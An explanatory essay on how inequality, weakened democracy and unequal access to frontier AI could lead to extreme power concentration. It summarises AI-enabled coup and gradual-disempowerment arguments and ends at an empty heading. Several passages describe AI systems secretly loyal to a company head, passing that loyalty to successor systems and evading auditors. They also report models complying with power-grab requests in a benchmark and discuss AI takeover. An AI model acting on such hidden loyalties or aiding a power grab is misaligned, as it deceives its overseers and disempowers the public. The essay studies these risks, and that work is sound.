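# How inequality, weakened democracy and unequal access to AI assistants raise the risk of extreme power concentration

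## What extreme power concentration is and what a power grab depends on

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a small group of people makes the most important decisions and everyone else can neither contest nor reverse this arrangement. Kings, juntas and monopolists have partly achieved it, but none has ever controlled the whole world. The subject has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that rulers and company heads have always needed other people to do. Researchers disagree about how much the risk depends on how evenly a society spreads wealth, how well its courts and parliaments restrain leaders, and who can use the strongest AI systems.

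The world is very unequal today but still a long way from extreme power concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, researcher Rose Hadshar's introduction to the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies. Walmart's revenue of about $680 billion is roughly 0.6% of world output, and even this overstates its share, because output figures count value added rather than sales.

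### Two definitions

80,000 Hours defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people can make all of the important decisions about the future. Even someone who seized the government of the most powerful country on Earth would not yet meet this definition, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. The definition sets no minimum duration. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that she distrusts claims about "forever" and would object to such a regime even if it lasted only ten years.

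Stead and Hobbs set a different test in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a post on the newsletter *Governing Transformative AI*. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They consider a concentration of power extreme if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it.

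A regime that runs the world for eight years and then collapses meets the first definition but not the second. Both probably cover a benevolent oligarchy that makes everyone rich but gives nobody a say, since Stead and Hobbs count political disempowerment as one way a majority can lose out.

Entrenchment is the hardest of the three parts to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that concentration alone is not enough to predict permanent disempowerment, and that a forecaster must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Stead and Hobbs list some possible reasons. A leader with AI might no longer need a ruling coalition that could turn on him. Rivals might fall too far behind to mount a challenge. Values built into AI systems might outlive the people who chose them, and a society might come to depend on those systems so heavily that it could not switch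 them off. As a criterion, entrenchment is more useful for ranking outcomes than for warning of them, because one can confirm it only late, when the knowledge is of little use.

No one has settled how few people must hold power for its concentration to count as extreme. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's note accompanying her article, reports that some people worry mainly about one ruler or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. The number affects how power is likely to become concentrated. It is hard for one person to end up in charge without grabbing power, but an oligarchy of thousands could form without any plot.

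### Power grabs and gradual concentration

A power grab is a deliberate attempt to gain control of a state or other major institution by illegitimate means. The best-known kind is the coup, a seizure of state power by force, the threat of force or another plainly unconstitutional act. Democratic backsliding is slower, with leaders who already hold office removing the checks on their power step by step. In gradual concentration, economic and political changes leave power in few hands without anyone planning to seize it.

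The word "illegitimate" is important in the first of these definitions. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models respond to people who want more power, uses "power grabbing" more broadly, for any case in which one party gains power by taking it from another. That includes a clerk who wants his manager's job. It excludes gaining power at nobody's expense and stripping someone of power without gaining any oneself.

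In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar classifies cases by whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and by whether the concentration is power-seeking or emergent. It is power-seeking if somebody consciously tried to bring it about, and emergent if it resulted from the way the whole system worked, with nobody aiming at it. She expects most real cases to mix the two. What follows covers only cases where humans end up with the power, since AI systems that take power for themselves belong to a neighbouring subject.

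Her axes don't include speed. A commenter suggested adding it, and she answered that speed and planning tend to go together but are different things. A second grid combines her own examples with two more familiar cases.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Soldiers take the capital overnight | A cabal of politicians spends ten years turning a democracy into a dictatorship |
| Unplanned | Competing firms release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, and within months people lose their grip on what is true | AI companies replace workers as the main source of state revenue, and governments lose a reason to please voters |

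Both cells in the bottom row count as gradual concentration because, despite the name, the lack of a plan defines the category. In practice, people disagree most about the top right-hand cell. As 80,000 Hours concedes, the line between a leader who is "only" backsliding and one carrying out a coup from inside the government is blurry, and where people draw it depends on their politics.

### Why rulers need so many people

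Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators need soldiers to apply force and civil servants to carry out orders. Large projects of any sort also depend on many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that needing so many people limits how crazy a project can be, because a coup or an invasion requires a great many people to go along with it.

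Rulers' need for other people's cooperation spreads power by giving those people leverage, which is the ability to influence the powerful by withholding something they need. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, and workers can strike. A ruler cannot confiscate labour as he might confiscate land, because if he locks workers up, he mostly loses their work. Taxpayers' influence is less visible. A government that depends on their earnings has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive, regardless of elections.

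A power grab also depends, less obviously, on officials. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* treats a legal system as a system of prediction, in which each official follows the rules about who may give orders because she expects other officials to follow them too. A usurper therefore has to change what officials expect of one another. This is difficult while they still expect each other to follow the old rules, but it can suddenly become easy once they start to doubt that.

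Although rulers depend on many people, a small group can often seize power as long as the others do nothing. 80,000 Hours reports that 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of coups as coordination games. Plotters can succeed without outfighting the army if they convince the other soldiers that the outcome is already decided, or keep them confused until it is.

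Being needed does not guarantee people a say either. Slave economies depended entirely on enslaved workers, who had little say in how they were ruled. People gain leverage from a ruler's need for them only when enough of them can act together to withhold what the ruler needs, and can bear the consequences.

AI could weaken this dependence in two ways, by providing systems loyal to one leader and by reducing the value of human work. An AI assistant, meaning an AI system that advises a person or organisation or acts on its behalf, can in principle refuse an order, as a soldier can, but current assistants do so inconsistently. When Martorell and colleagues asked 24 models for help taking power from a whole society, the models refused 41.3% of the time on average, against 13.8% when the target was one individual. The requests named no method, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step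 reasoning, so these rates may not carry over to a real plot. Average refusal across all the requests ranged from 1.3% for the most compliant model to 35.2% for the least. Unlike a general, who has to work with the soldiers he has, someone with a choice of AI models can pick a more compliant one.

### What a background condition is

A background condition is a feature of society that makes a power grab or gradual concentration of power more likely without directly bringing it about. Moritz von Knebel similarly treats democracy as a historical exception that depends on particular circumstances, which may not last. Inequality, weakened democracy and unequal access to AI assistants are the three conditions at the centre of the debate about AI.

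Economic inequality is the first. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, is based on research that found inequality to be the key structural predictor of democratic erosion today. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income.

The best-known measures of democratic backsliding are the indices from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks country experts to score things such as the independence of courts and the fairness of elections.

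The last condition is unequal access to AI assistants, and in particular to frontier models. These are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not they have been released. In the extreme case, called exclusive access, only a few people can use the most capable systems. There is no standard index of access, so researchers use proxies such as price, the delay before a model's release, or the ownership of computing power. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google own over two-thirds of computing power.

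None of these is purely a background condition. A president who packs the courts may be making a successor's coup easier, or may be partway through a slow power grab of his own. Wealth held by a few people can make a power grab easier, but it is also already a form of concentrated power. The same fact can be a background condition in one causal account and play a different role in another.

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar builds on Nora Ammann's ideas to distinguish three kinds of checks on power: formal checks such as law and elections, hard-power checks such as widely spread capital and military force, and soft checks such as access to information. Eroding one kind makes it much easier to erode the others. Hadshar worries far more about the formal checks once hard power and the ability to understand events are already concentrated in a few hands.

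### A small model of the decision

A toy calculation shows how a condition can matter without doing anything itself. It is an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk. Suppose that a would-be usurper succeeds with probability p, gains G if he succeeds and loses L if he fails, with both measured against leaving things alone. If he cares only about the average outcome, he acts when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

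Rearranging gives p > L / (G + L), and the right-hand side is his threshold.

Let G = 1 and L = 4, so that failure is four times as bad as success is good. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.8. A plotter who rates his chances at 0.6 does not act, because his expected result is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Now suppose that captured courts would punish him only lightly, so that L falls to 1. The threshold drops to 0.5 and his expected result rises to 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so he acts, even though he is no stronger or more ambitious than before.

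A condition can also raise p. Great wealth might buy the acquiescence of key officers, and a better AI assistant might produce a better plan. Because there is a threshold, changes that are too small to prompt a power grab on their own can prompt one together. A plotter with p = 0.4 and L = 4 does not act if only p rises to 0.6 or only L falls to 1, but he does if both change. A study that looked at one condition at a time could therefore find no effect from either and miss the danger of their combined effect.

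A condition can also put more people in a position to try. If each of n people independently has a 2% chance of finding the odds good enough, the chance that at least one makes an attempt is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five people and about 64% for fifty. This is a reason against simply spreading powerful tools widely, although each contender would also face more rivals, which should lower p.

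The model leaves out that plotters misjudge their chances and that some act because they expect a purge if they wait. It also doesn't cover gradual concentration, where there is no usurper to make the calculation, and it treats p as fixed. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) offers a fuller, related model in which a ruler's power is the probability of defeating the opposition in a fight, and the ruler gets chances over time to grab more power.

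### Three views of the danger

On the first view, a power grab depends mainly on who controls advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group could use such systems to seize power even in an established democracy. The danger would be greatest after an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In the model, the threshold is always below 1, so a group that is nearly certain to succeed will exceed it however healthy the courts are. Background conditions then usually make little difference.

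On the second view, people lose power because their work loses value, whether or not anyone plots to seize power. The share of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital (the labour share) shrinks, and states come to rely on revenue from AI. Supporters of this view point to the resource curse, the claim that governments become less accountable when they rely on resource revenue instead of citizens' taxes. On this view, inequality and weak institutions contribute heavily to the risk, and slow AI progress would not obviously reduce it.

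The third view is that power will probably stay spread out. 80,000 Hours does not share this view but gives three reasons for it: AI may prove less capable than its developers hope, the leading developer may not stay far ahead, and people who hold power today, including voters, will fight to keep it if they can see what is happening.

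## The case that control of advanced AI is the main danger

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the fullest case for the first view in *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They consider AI systems far more capable than any available at the time. These systems would outdo the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They don't claim to know when such systems will arrive, but they say many researchers and company heads find five to ten years plausible. If the systems were as efficient as a human brain, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

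The argument makes few other assumptions. It applies to both democracies and dictatorships, whether there is one leading AI company or several, although having only one would make the danger considerably worse. It also doesn't require engineers to know how to make AI reliably do what its owners want. A leader who wrongly believed that his AI systems were obedient could still use them to seize power, though they might later take that power from him.

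### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The first of the three risk factors is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader or a small group. Developers can build loyalty into an AI system, so a leader wouldn't have to earn and keep it as a general does with soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this to happen by default, because they expect strong pressure for AI to follow the law, particularly in government and the armed forces. But people at the top of institutions already have authority, and they would like obedient staff even if they aren't thinking of seizing power.

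It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do instead. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what the law is, and the system may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots, though nobody need be planning a coup at that point. The army trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

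The second risk factor is hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for somebody else. The head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI systems had replaced the researchers who might otherwise notice. Systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems they helped to build, some of which might end up in government or the army. In 2025, hidden loyalties would have been very difficult to create unnoticed, because deceptive AI was still crude and took a lot of technical work to produce. Detection methods will improve too, but Davidson and his colleagues worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models.

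Exclusive access, the third, could come about if the number of leading developers shrinks, which may happen as costs rise, as one company's AI speeds up its own research, or as a government merges several projects into one. Access may also narrow inside each developer. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, but many employees can use them during that time because they need them for their work. If AI took over the research, those employees would no longer need access, and a chief executive or a senior official might be among the few people left with full access. Those few might also be able to hide how capable their systems had become.

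The three reinforce one another, but they aren't equally important. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (August 2025), Davidson considers an executive coup, in which a head of state carries democratic backsliding to its end. He thinks openly loyal AI throughout the government and army could be enough by itself. The president would not need a brilliant AI adviser, because the strategy is obvious. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough alone, and thinks its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems into important institutions. If he is right, who controls the army's AI matters more than the gap between the president's AI assistant and everyone else's.

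### Why established democracies are exposed

According to *AI-enabled coups*, mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson told AXRP that this is especially clear in the United States, where military personnel firmly oppose breaking the law and believe they owe their loyalty to the Constitution. A president would find it hard to get their help in seizing power illegally.

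Robots would have no such loyalty, so somebody would have to choose what they were loyal to. Davidson thinks that current American law might allow the armed forces to program them to obey the president as commander-in-chief. He believes this would violate the clear intention of the Constitution, but its text makes no provision for robot armies. A president could also present this obedience as established practice, since no one has expected a drone to check whether an order is legal before carrying it out.

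Refusal can also undo a coup that has already succeeded. Davidson mentions that military rulers in Ghana eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. The rulers needed those people to keep the country running, but a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could use AI to replace them.

A small force can seize power if the rest of the army stands by, so even a partly automated army could pose these risks. For the same reason, designing most military AI to do nothing in a constitutional crisis would be a poor safeguard if a small minority of the machines were loyal to a plotter.

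Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reached it roughly by assuming that two doubtful steps each had a 40% chance, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. He then said the figure should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either the government or a company. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger.

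His doubts about a company seizing power are more informative. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup, since manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons and the army buys from several of them. AI could remove both obstacles. But a company would have to keep its AI's loyalty to it secret for years, while new testing methods might expose it at any time. That loyalty would also have to survive in a military using hundreds of different systems, with contractors checking the designs. A president could instead act openly and claim that the actions were legitimate.

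### The objection that armies are slow to buy technology

Much of this assumes that armed forces will hand important work to AI without careful checks. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies don't normally adopt technology this way. Procurement is slow, existing suppliers don't want to lose their contracts, and people resist machines they don't understand. If armies adopt AI that slowly, someone should have plenty of time to notice a dangerous chain of command and stop it.

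Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow but pointed to the Manhattan Project, which took only four or five years because its leaders believed they were racing the Nazis to the bomb. She expects military competition to drive AI adoption too, but conceded that the United States may move slowly if China does.

The example supports only part of her argument. It shows that a frightened government can build a new weapon quickly, but the bomb didn't require the army to give up its soldiers or change its chain of command.

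Her other answers don't depend on speed in the same way. She said slow procurement makes her more worried, because an army that has bought little AI will have had little practice vetting it. She fears a long delay followed by a sudden rush, and would be more comfortable with a steady medium pace. Even an army with plenty of time might struggle to vet AI if one supplier were far ahead of the others, since only that supplier's AI would be capable enough to inspect that supplier's products. And partial automation could be enough for a coup.

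The objection is therefore a better reason to expect delay than to expect safety. How much the delay helps depends on whether armies use it to learn how to test these systems and to decide who may give the systems orders. The delay also does not affect civilian departments, which can replace staff with AI without buying weapons.

### How AI raises the background risk

*AI-enabled coups* also considers how AI would affect ordinary coups and democratic backsliding in countries whose armies still consist of people. Background conditions enter the argument here.

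Turmoil is one factor that could raise the risk of extreme power concentration. AI could put many people out of work, intensify rivalry between states and create bitter new disputes, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Misuse of AI could cause disasters. Researchers have linked such upheaval to coups and democratic backsliding. Another factor is weaker accountability. Taxes on AI companies could bring on something like the resource curse and leave citizens less able to resist a leader who wants more power.

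AI would also change what leaders can do with powers they already hold. Governments seldom use all their legal powers because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office has only enough inspectors to examine one company in a hundred thoroughly. A minister who wanted to harass companies that fund the opposition would have to pull inspectors off other work, and people would notice. With cheap AI labour, the office could examine all of those companies without neglecting its other work. The minister would need no new law, and each case might be sound. The abuse would be in the choice of companies, which a judge who saw one case at a time could easily miss. The same labour could help a government catch fraud fairly, so the extra capacity is dangerous only when someone can direct it against opponents.

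Officials also act as a check on a head of state, because they use discretion in carrying out orders and sometimes refuse or tell the press. Replacing them with loyal AI would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most concerned about this happening in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

They don't sort these changes by how capable the AI has to be, but their descriptions suggest a rough order. The last row of the table covers the direct help a leader might get from exclusive access.

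| Change | What AI would have to do | Does it take superhuman AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Turmoil | Displace workers, divide voters or sharpen rivalry between states | No |
| Selective enforcement | Do routine legal and investigative work cheaply | No |
| Loyal subordinates | Do officials' jobs well enough to replace them | No, but it takes AI about as capable as those officials |
| Weaker accountability | Earn so much that governments can live on taxes from AI | Probably not, but AI would have to do much of the economy's work |
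| One leader outmanoeuvring all opponents | Plan and persuade far better than anyone on the other side | Probably, and the opponents must lack access to similar AI |

Only the last row clearly involves the superhuman systems that the paper is about. The others could begin earlier and build up gradually, and none requires one developer to be far ahead. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even a president's deployment of personally loyal military AI wouldn't require a large intelligence explosion, and that several evenly matched companies could be selling to the government. In her account, it would happen because the government was already backsliding and the companies had failed to act together to stop it from misusing their systems.

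### Why rules about control come first

None of the three risk factors concerns how a country distributes its wealth or how well its courts work. On this view, inequality and democratic backsliding increase the danger, but the outcome depends on the rules about who controls advanced AI. A country with modest inequality and respected judges would still be at risk if its robots obeyed one person, and it might be less safe than a more troubled country where no one person could command many robots.

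*AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. No individual should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use AI from several independent developers. Government AI should not serve a political party. Developers should widely share AI that is good at strategy, but limit more dangerous capabilities to several trusted bodies. Davidson told AXRP that even two separate developers would provide much of the benefit, since each one's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties.

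An obvious weakness of such rules is that a leader strong enough to seize power may also be strong enough to scrap them. The paper accepts that this could happen but argues that many leaders are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Rules could keep that chance from arising. Some would also be hard for one person to remove, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control.

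This answer works less well where courts and parliaments are already weak. A contract restrains a president only if a judge will enforce it against him and he will obey the judge. Davidson thinks fairly autocratic states, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed at least half of the process, and he admits that avoiding it sometimes feels a bit hopeless to him. Treating backsliding as a mere amplifier seems about right for a coup by a company, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view of these states. When the threat comes from a head of state, the condition of the institutions helps determine whether anyone can adopt the rules and enforce them.

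Rules can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that audits for hidden loyalties make a coup by a company less likely but may also weaken companies as a check on an abusive government. Closer government oversight of developers involves a similar trade-off. Even a rule that AI must follow the law has a drawback, as Davidson conceded when his interviewer, Daniel Filan, reminded him that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. An army of machines that always upheld existing law might prevent justified rebellions as well as coups.

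### Davidson and Hadshar on how much power grabs matter

Although Hadshar helped write *AI-enabled coups*, she and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are. Davidson told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups second among the dangers of advanced AI, behind a takeover by AI systems. He ranks them first after accounting for how few people work on them. Hadshar thinks power grabs are plausible and may matter a great deal, but she told 80,000 Hours that wealth and people's ability to understand events deserve more attention, on the margin, than Davidson gives them. She added that he doesn't ignore either.

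Part of her reason is that she suspects power grabs will often come at the end of a long and messy process, when the world already looks very different. A plan to protect today's American government from a coup may be of little use if power is eventually seized by a new organisation of people and AI that nobody has yet imagined. If she had to choose one area to work on, she would choose helping people see what is going on, because that would help against both power grabs and gradual concentration of power.

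The disagreement is largely about what happens before anyone has a loyal army of machines. Davidson's priorities look right if armies and ministries adopt such systems while today's institutions still work, because rules written now could then prevent a coup. But if AI takes over most paid work first, the public may already have lost much of its power to object by the time these systems are adopted.

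## The case that people lose power when their work loses value

Power could also concentrate without a plot if AI took away most people's leverage. People can demand only as much as the other side would lose without them, and most citizens' leverage comes from their work, their taxes and their willingness to serve in the army or police.

### What people can withhold

Work matters most, because it lets people influence the economy both by striking and by choosing how to spend their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Most people depend on wages to buy things, so if they lost their work, they would lose much of their power as consumers as well as their power to strike.

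Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, whereas AI may eventually work that out as well as do the arithmetic.

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job in 2030 for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Suppose an analyst earns $50,000 and brings in $80,000. If nobody else can do her job, she can demand up to $80,000 by threatening to leave, because her employer would lose that much without her. Once the AI system is on sale, her employer can replace her for $10,000, so she cannot hold out for more than that. She loses this bargaining power even if the company never buys the system, so a count of the jobs AI has replaced would miss part of the loss. Kulveit and his co-authors add that people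 may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them even easier to replace.

Taxes give citizens leverage because governments want productive taxpayers and also rely on most people paying without being forced to. If AI companies paid most of the tax, it would hardly matter if everyone else refused to pay. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue for the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards Saudi Arabia's pattern as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

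The influence that taxpayers lost would pass to whoever funded the government instead. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need support. The government would then have to strike a deal with AI companies, which would gain a say in what it funds. Carvalho also thinks the very rich might find a way to pay little tax. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, leaving no sales or wages to tax. In that case, governments would be short of money rather than well funded by AI revenue, but ordinary taxpayers would lose their influence either way.

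Governments recruit soldiers and police from the population they rule, so if they treat that population too badly, the security forces may overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Following the scholar Charles Tilly, Kulveit and his colleagues argue that the need for motivated armies also encouraged states to educate people and extend political rights. Robots would remove that need, much as loyal AI officials would remove the need for willing civil servants.

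AI could also make revolt harder. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce it. This evidence is stronger than most of the evidence for the argument because it concerns something governments already do. It shows that surveillance can deter street protests, but people could still do damage by refusing to work.

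People would probably lose these forms of leverage at different times. Drago and Laine expect AI to take over office work first, because robotics is less advanced. Soldiers, drivers and electricians might therefore keep their leverage for some time after analysts and lawyers lost theirs, and could choose to use it to protect everyone else's position.

### How AI turns money into labour

While most people's work lost value, the rich would be able to do more with their money. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of a billionaire who wants more people to work for him. Today he has to find people with the right skills, and some of them will refuse to do what he wants. Organisations also tend to reach a size beyond which extra staff stop helping, and new workers take many years to grow up. With AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI. A shortage of chips might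 slow him down, but Hadshar expects money to bring results, and results to bring more money and power, much faster than they do now.

Drago and Laine make a similar point about talent. An investor who isn't a scientist struggles to tell which scientists are brilliant, and the brilliant ones often care more about their work than about money. This is one reason small start-ups can beat rich companies and people who begin with nothing sometimes become powerful. But anyone with enough money could run many copies of a proven AI researcher, and an investment fund might launch hundreds of AI-run companies without any human founders. Newcomers would then lose one of their main ways of challenging people who already have power.

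Faster growth does not by itself make wealth more unequal among the owners of capital. If one owner has ten times as much as another and both earn 10% a year, the ratio stays at ten to one over time. If the richer owner earns 15%, the ratio reaches about 24 to one after twenty years. Hadshar expects a gap in returns like this because she thinks rich people will have better access to AI and get more labour for each dollar. Without that advantage, AI could still widen the gap between owners and workers, but it might leave power with millions of shareholders instead of a handful of people.

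### Three versions of the argument

Drago and Laine think AI could reduce governments' incentive to care about ordinary people, as oil does in the resource curse. They call this the intelligence curse, and expect companies to behave in the same way. Technology companies have offered engineers free meals and laundry because they needed their work and would have struggled to replace them. Even jobs that people want humans to do might not be safe. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay for schools themselves.

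Competition could make it harder for leaders who want to look after their citizens to do so. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a study by McInnes and colleagues, which holds that states must organise themselves to compete with other states. When weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Power spread out when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. On this reasoning, AI could concentrate power as bronze did. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI.

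Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable and accept that culture and institutions can resist economic pressure. They expect at best a society like a much richer Norway in which almost nobody can rise or fall, and think that at worst humanity could die out. They also expect several powerful developers and slower AI progress than in the most dramatic forecasts, so their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

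Kulveit and his colleagues argue more broadly that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of the three can work without them. Culture is the least obvious case. In the past, ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out, because communities that adopted them lost out to others. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas by themselves, such an ideology could survive even after ruining its followers.

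They also think that losses in one area would cause losses in the others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies with a far larger share of the economy could do the same to win lighter regulation, which would help them grow further. Nobody would have to plan this, because each company or government could have its own sensible reason to use more AI.

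The two accounts differ most over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly expect states, companies and wealthy people to gain power, at least for a while. Kulveit and his colleagues think even ministers and chief executives might eventually lose control to AI systems that work too fast for them to follow. But most people could lose their influence long before the last few leaders did, so much of the argument applies either way.

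Hadshar's version is the most directly political. She doesn't expect the United States to take away people's votes, but in the future she describes, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and major investments and shapes what people believe.

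The least convincing part of Hadshar's scenario is how the candidates are chosen. American parties mostly pick candidates in primary elections, so the companies would have to influence millions of voters or get the rules changed. The scenario therefore relies heavily on AI being very good at shaping opinion. But people could lose their economic value even if AI lacked that ability, and they might then use their votes to take power back.

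Her interviewer, Qureshi, objected more broadly that rich democracies let unemployed and retired people vote, and broadly look after their interests, even though these people are not economically productive. Hadshar agreed that values affect who gets a say but did not want to rely on them, because most of the world's people do not live in democracies and beliefs could change quickly once AI writes more of what people read.

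Retired people can stop working without losing political rights, but they usually worked and paid taxes earlier in life, and younger workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to need one. People with power would have no such reason to support a population that had never worked. Qureshi suggested that the change might therefore come a generation later, when leaders no longer felt attached to the values of a working society.

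### Why welfare payments would not restore leverage

Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Hadshar expects some redistribution, though she fears that rich countries would share little with poor ones. Her main concern is that people living on state payments could do little if the government later abused its power. They could not pressure it with a general strike, as workers can, and refusing the payments would only save the government money.

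Kulveit and his co-authors argue that payments could even reverse the relationship by giving the state leverage over its citizens. A government that provided nearly everyone's income could threaten to cut off its opponents. Drago and Laine worry that an autocrat who responds to unrest with generous welfare can return to repression once the threat has passed. Carvalho doubts that leaders would pay for a universal income at all, since they would have no material interest in a healthy or educated population.

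Davidson suggests that the state could make people less dependent on its goodwill by using taxes on AI to give everyone capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. This would probably be safer than an annual payment, because a hostile government would have to confiscate people's property openly instead of cutting a budget. Shareholders can also vote on who runs a company, so widely shared ownership might give people a new kind of leverage if they could act together.

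They would still depend on the state, however. In comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the post where Davidson made his proposal, Kulveit replied that property rights have value only if a state enforces them. Another commenter, answering on his behalf, added that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The commenter also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI companies.

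### Davidson's criticism and the replies

In his post, which he calls very rough notes, Davidson mainly criticizes the argument made by Kulveit and his colleagues. He thinks the convincing versions of it either rely on misaligned AI, which doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or end with power concentrated among humans.

He first argues that if human work became worthless, income would still go to the owners of capital, who would be people. They could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy might push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems little to save.

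Davidson makes a similar argument about politics. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With honest and capable AI advisers, they would learn that they were losing control, and they are few enough to agree on how to stop it. He guesses that if developers can reliably make AI do what people want, every human losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

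Davidson accepts much of the case for gradual concentration. He agrees that governments could lose their reason to serve citizens, and that a small elite could gain power just by letting markets and culture take their course. He worries more about coups because he expects them to concentrate power more than gradual change would. He mainly disagrees with Kulveit about whether the elite would lose power too.

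Kulveit replied that the danger exists even if AI is aligned in the narrow sense of doing roughly what its developer wants. People can own something or hold an office without really controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say over how it is spent. Similarly, AI systems in government might serve the institution while its nominal leaders approve decisions they did not shape.

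Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after defying their parliaments, and James II lost his throne. This history fits the leverage argument better than the idea that everyone gradually loses power, because the kings lost to other people who could raise armies and refuse taxes.

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that leaders might see the danger and still fail to stop it. They might not agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperation, or they might accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years before AI took over. Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected, but he still considered it less worrying than coups or AI systems that seek power for themselves.

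His suggestion that people can deal with the problem as it appears matters more for ordinary citizens. He argues that a gradual danger gives everyone time to understand it and get help from better AI. But in this case people may be losing the power they would need to respond. If workers wait for proof that AI can replace them, their strikes may no longer hurt anyone. Voters would have longer to act, as long as election results still mattered.

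### What the argument needs to be true

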